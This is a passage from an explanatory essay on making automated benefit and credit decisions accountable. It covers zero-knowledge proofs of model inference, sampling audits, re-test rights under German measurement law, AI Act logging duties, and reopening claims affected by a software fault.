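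The assessor could print the commitment to version 4.1 on the certificate. If the agency had to publish the commitment to its current version before each month's claims arrived, April's commitment would not match the certificate, and the agency would have to explain why. Publishing in advance would also show that nobody adjusted the rule after seeing a particular claimant.

But the agency could publish the value for version 4.1 while running version 4.2. It could also refuse to open the commitment. Kroll and colleagues note that a refusal reveals misconduct but not what kind, and that an oversight authority might then assume the worst about the missing file.

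They therefore add zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For each claim, the agency makes three commitments:

- A, to the decision rule
- B, to the claimant's data
- C, to the decision

The agency then proves that applying the rule in A to the data in B gives the decision in C. If version 4.1 would have paid the supplement, the agency can't produce a valid proof that links the certificate's A to a refusal. It could give the claimant the opening keys for B and C, letting her check her own data while the rule stayed secret. As with software independence in voting, an error in the software that ran could not change the result unnoticed.

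Most benefits agencies should not need zero-knowledge proofs. Their rules come from public law, so a tribunal can open the commitments and rerun the stored version. The proofs are more useful where secrecy is justified. Kroll and colleagues mention the signs of evasion that a tax authority looks for, which tax cheats could avoid if they knew them.

### What a proof costs in 2026

Proving a result takes far longer than computing it. In a test reported in *zkComposer* (2026), a model produced its response in 0.095 seconds, while the proof for 64 tokens (words or parts of words) took 147.7 seconds, about 1,600 times as long.

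The methods are improving quickly. *ZKTorch* (2025) cut the time to prove a run of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 3,601 seconds to 599. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) can prove whole answers from GPT-2 at 174 tokens a minute, and checking a proof takes less than four seconds.

The table adds results from *Jolt Atlas* (2026), *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Lim and Yong's *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), and Xia, Xu and Wang's review, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). The researchers used different hardware and settings, so the figures show what is possible but are not a ranking of the methods.

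| Model | Parameters | What the proof covers | Speed or time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | A complete run | 14 seconds on a laptop | *Jolt Atlas* |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | A whole answer | 86 tokens a minute | Gailly and colleagues |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | A complete run | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | One request at a time | 53 tokens a second | Xia and colleagues |
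| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 5 of the 163 parts of a run | 1,259 seconds | Lim and Yong |

The Gemma 4 figure comes from a company called Attestable and is much better than the others. If other systems reach that speed, proving time will no longer be a good reason to leave a language model's decisions unproved.

Models that score loans or benefit claims are often much smaller, and proofs for them already take little compute. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) describes a system that suits such models. The company first proves that its model meets a fairness threshold. It then answers clients without proving each answer, so the system adds only about a quarter of a second to each one. Each client also gives the auditor a commitment to the query, so the company can't change its records later. The auditor then checks a sample of the answers, and the company has to prove that the certified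 model produced them. This prevents the company from showing the auditor one model and using another on its customers. The audit takes about 0.005 seconds per decision for a simple scoring formula and 9.7 seconds for a neural network with 42.5 million parameters.

Sampling can also make it practical to prove decisions made by larger models. Suppose the agency with 100,000 claims runs the 7-billion-parameter model once per decision. Proving every decision would occupy one processor for about 449 days. If the agency commits to every decision but proves only a random 500 for the auditors and the 100 under appeal for the people who appealed, the processor needs less than three days.

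Sampling works only if the operator can't predict or choose which parts will be checked. Lim and Yong divide a run of the 70-billion-parameter model into 163 parts, prove the two at the ends, and choose three of the other 161 at random. If exactly one of the 161 is false, the sample has a 1.9 percent (3/161) chance of including it. An operator that falsified one of these parts in each of 160 separately sampled runs would have a 95 percent chance of failing at least one check.

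But if the sample depends only on what the operator commits to, the operator can keep making new commitments until the sample misses the false part. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore want someone else to supply a random number after the operator has committed. Kroll and colleagues raise a similar concern about visa lotteries, where an official could rerun the draw until a favoured applicant won.

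### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the operator followed the rule, but not that the rule was right or the data were true. If the agency's file contains a stranger's earnings, B is a commitment to those earnings, and the proof is still valid. If version 4.1 had already contained the housing fault, every wrongful refusal would also have come with a valid proof. All 2,000 wrong decisions in the hypothetical agency could therefore have valid proofs.

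Kroll and colleagues make the same point about software verification, which can show that a program matches its specification but not that the specification is lawful or good policy. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replies that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code.

The proof may concern a different model from the one the assessor tested. To make proofs practical, researchers usually convert a model to simpler arithmetic, which can change its answers. When Lim and Yong converted a small language model, it chose the same next token as the original only about 85 percent of the time. The assessor should therefore test the converted model if the proofs will refer to it.

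Whether a decision follows the law is a separate question, and researchers have started to automate part of it. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) used a language model to translate the rules of CalFresh, California's food benefit, into formal logic. A program then checked whether the reasons officials had given in 50 disputed cases were consistent with those rules. For example, if a notice refused a household because its income of $2,000 was over the limit, but the limit was $2,200, the program would report a conflict and identify the rule the notice contradicts.

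This could catch the housing fault in version 4.1, because the program compares the refusal with the law rather than with the agency's own specification. But a conflict shows only that the explanation was bad, and the household may still be ineligible for another reason. The language model could also mistranslate the law, and the program would then apply the mistranslation to every case.

### Re-testing a device on request

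German measurement law offers an older example of how an individual's doubts can lead to an official test. Under section 39 of the Measurement and Verification Act, anyone who can show a justified interest in whether a device measures correctly can request a special test, as Bayerisches Landesamt für Maß und Gewicht's *Befundprüfungen von Versorgungsmessgeräten* (2021) explains for utility meters. A household that doubts its water bill, for example, can have the meter tested without waiting for the next routine verification.

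The PTB says that only a re-test can settle whether an individual speed camera has a defect. A re-test can detect that a camera has drifted since its last verification, but it is much less likely to find a rare design fault like the Leivtec XV3's. It also examines the camera as it is now, and somebody may have repaired it since the disputed reading.

Cost and access limit the right further. The applicant normally pays if the device passes, and a 2025 Bundestag paper on higher fees acknowledges that people who request tests of utility meters that turn out to be sound will bear some of the cost. In the case behind VG München's *Urteil v. 03.06.2025* (2025), a judgment of Munich's administrative court, the Bavarian authority tested a speed camera at a man's request in July 2023. Almost a year later it decided that he had lacked a legitimate interest, withdrew the test certificate and charged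 him €150, more than most people would risk to dispute a €70 fine.

If a camera passes a test in October and fails a re-test the following June, every driver it caught in those eight months has a reason to doubt the reading. Officials should tell these drivers, because most would never think to ask for a test.

Software is easier to re-test than a camera because a stored copy of version 4.1 does not wear out, and the agency can run it years later on the same data. A version of section 39 for benefits software could let a claimant ask an independent body to re-run her case, at the agency's expense if the result was wrong. This would work only if the agency had kept both the software and her case file.

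### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. For benefits and credit, these duties start with the other high-risk rules in December 2027.

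The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For remote face recognition, the Act also lists minimum contents, such as the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. It has no such list for benefits or credit, so a provider might argue that it can comply without logging everything a claimant would need to dispute a decision. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since many claimants will take longer than that to discover an error, find an adviser and reach a tribunal.

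Buscemi and colleagues suggest checking that a system records its actions and decisions in "tamper-evident" logs, which show whether someone has altered them. As with their other checks on human oversight, an assessor could confirm that this safeguard exists without testing it. A better assessment would include altering an old entry to see whether anyone noticed.

Providers must also report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An organisation using the system must inform the provider if it discovers such an incident. The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in ways that could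 affect later analysis of the cause.

An incident report could turn one claimant's complaint into an examination of the whole system. But a missing housing supplement might not count as a serious incident unless it also involved something like discrimination. The Act requires the provider to take corrective action, but it does not expressly require the agency to reopen decisions the fault has already affected.

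### From one appeal to every affected claim

Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may indicate a flaw serious enough to require redesigning the system or shutting it down. The number alone is a poor signal because most people never appeal, but the nature of the appeals can be much more informative. Suppose that in the hypothetical agency, people who moved mid-month make up 1 percent of the 100,000 claimants but brought 40 of the 100 successful appeals. The agency should then run a new test of the software, even though the overall appeal rate is low.

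Suppose the test finds that the housing fault caused 800 of the 2,000 wrong decisions, while separate data errors caused the other 1,200. Five percent of each group had already appealed and won. Who else gets the right decision depends on what the agency has to do next:

| What the agency must do | People it puts right, housing fault | People it puts right, data errors | Decisions still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
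| Correct only the claims under appeal | 40 of 800 | 60 of 1,200 | 1,900 |
| Also repair the software | 40 of 800 | 60 of 1,200 | 1,900, but no new housing errors |
| Also reopen every claim with the fault | 800 of 800 | 60 of 1,200 | 1,140 |

The duty to reopen helps 760 people who never appealed. In principle, the first successful appeal would have been enough to help them all, if the tribunal or the agency had asked why that claimant lost her supplement.

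The duty doesn't help the 1,140 people with other errors, but some of those errors may share a cause even if they look unrelated. If the agency put a stranger's earnings in one file because it matches tax records by name alone, it can search for every claimant whose date of birth differs from the one on the tax record.

Finding the affected claims also depends on the records. If the case files include moving dates, the agency can list everyone who moved mid-month and rerun their claims on the repaired software. If only the logs contain those dates and the agency deletes its logs after six months, by the end of the year it can no longer identify about half of the people affected.

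An audit finding should trigger the same duty. Auditors who sample 500 of the 100,000 files should expect to find about four with the housing fault, so they could discover it before anyone appeals. They would then need the power to order a search for similar cases, much as a risk-limiting audit can lead to a full hand count.

A duty to reopen makes losing an appeal much more expensive. If the supplement is worth $600, correcting one claim costs the agency $600, while correcting 800 costs $480,000. The agency would have a strong reason to pay the claimant quietly before the tribunal rules, as Centrelink did with debts under Robodebt. The duty should therefore apply once the agency knows the cause of the error, whether it lost the appeal, settled or discovered the fault itself. An outside body could check a random sample of the claims that the agency left closed.

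Reopening cases can also hurt people. If the same fault led the agency to overpay some claimants, they could face debts for a mistake they didn't make, and advisers might hesitate to expose the fault. The agency could avoid this by correcting future payments without demanding the money back.

The law also has to say how far back the corrections go. From 2011, British officials moved people from older incapacity benefits to Employment and Support Allowance, and often failed to check whether they qualified for its income-related part. By 2018 the government estimated that it had underpaid about 70,000 people. It first planned to repay them only from October 2014, the date of a tribunal ruling on the issue, because British law limits arrears for the period before a test case. After a legal challenge, it agreed in July 2018 to pay them from the date they moved to the new benefit.
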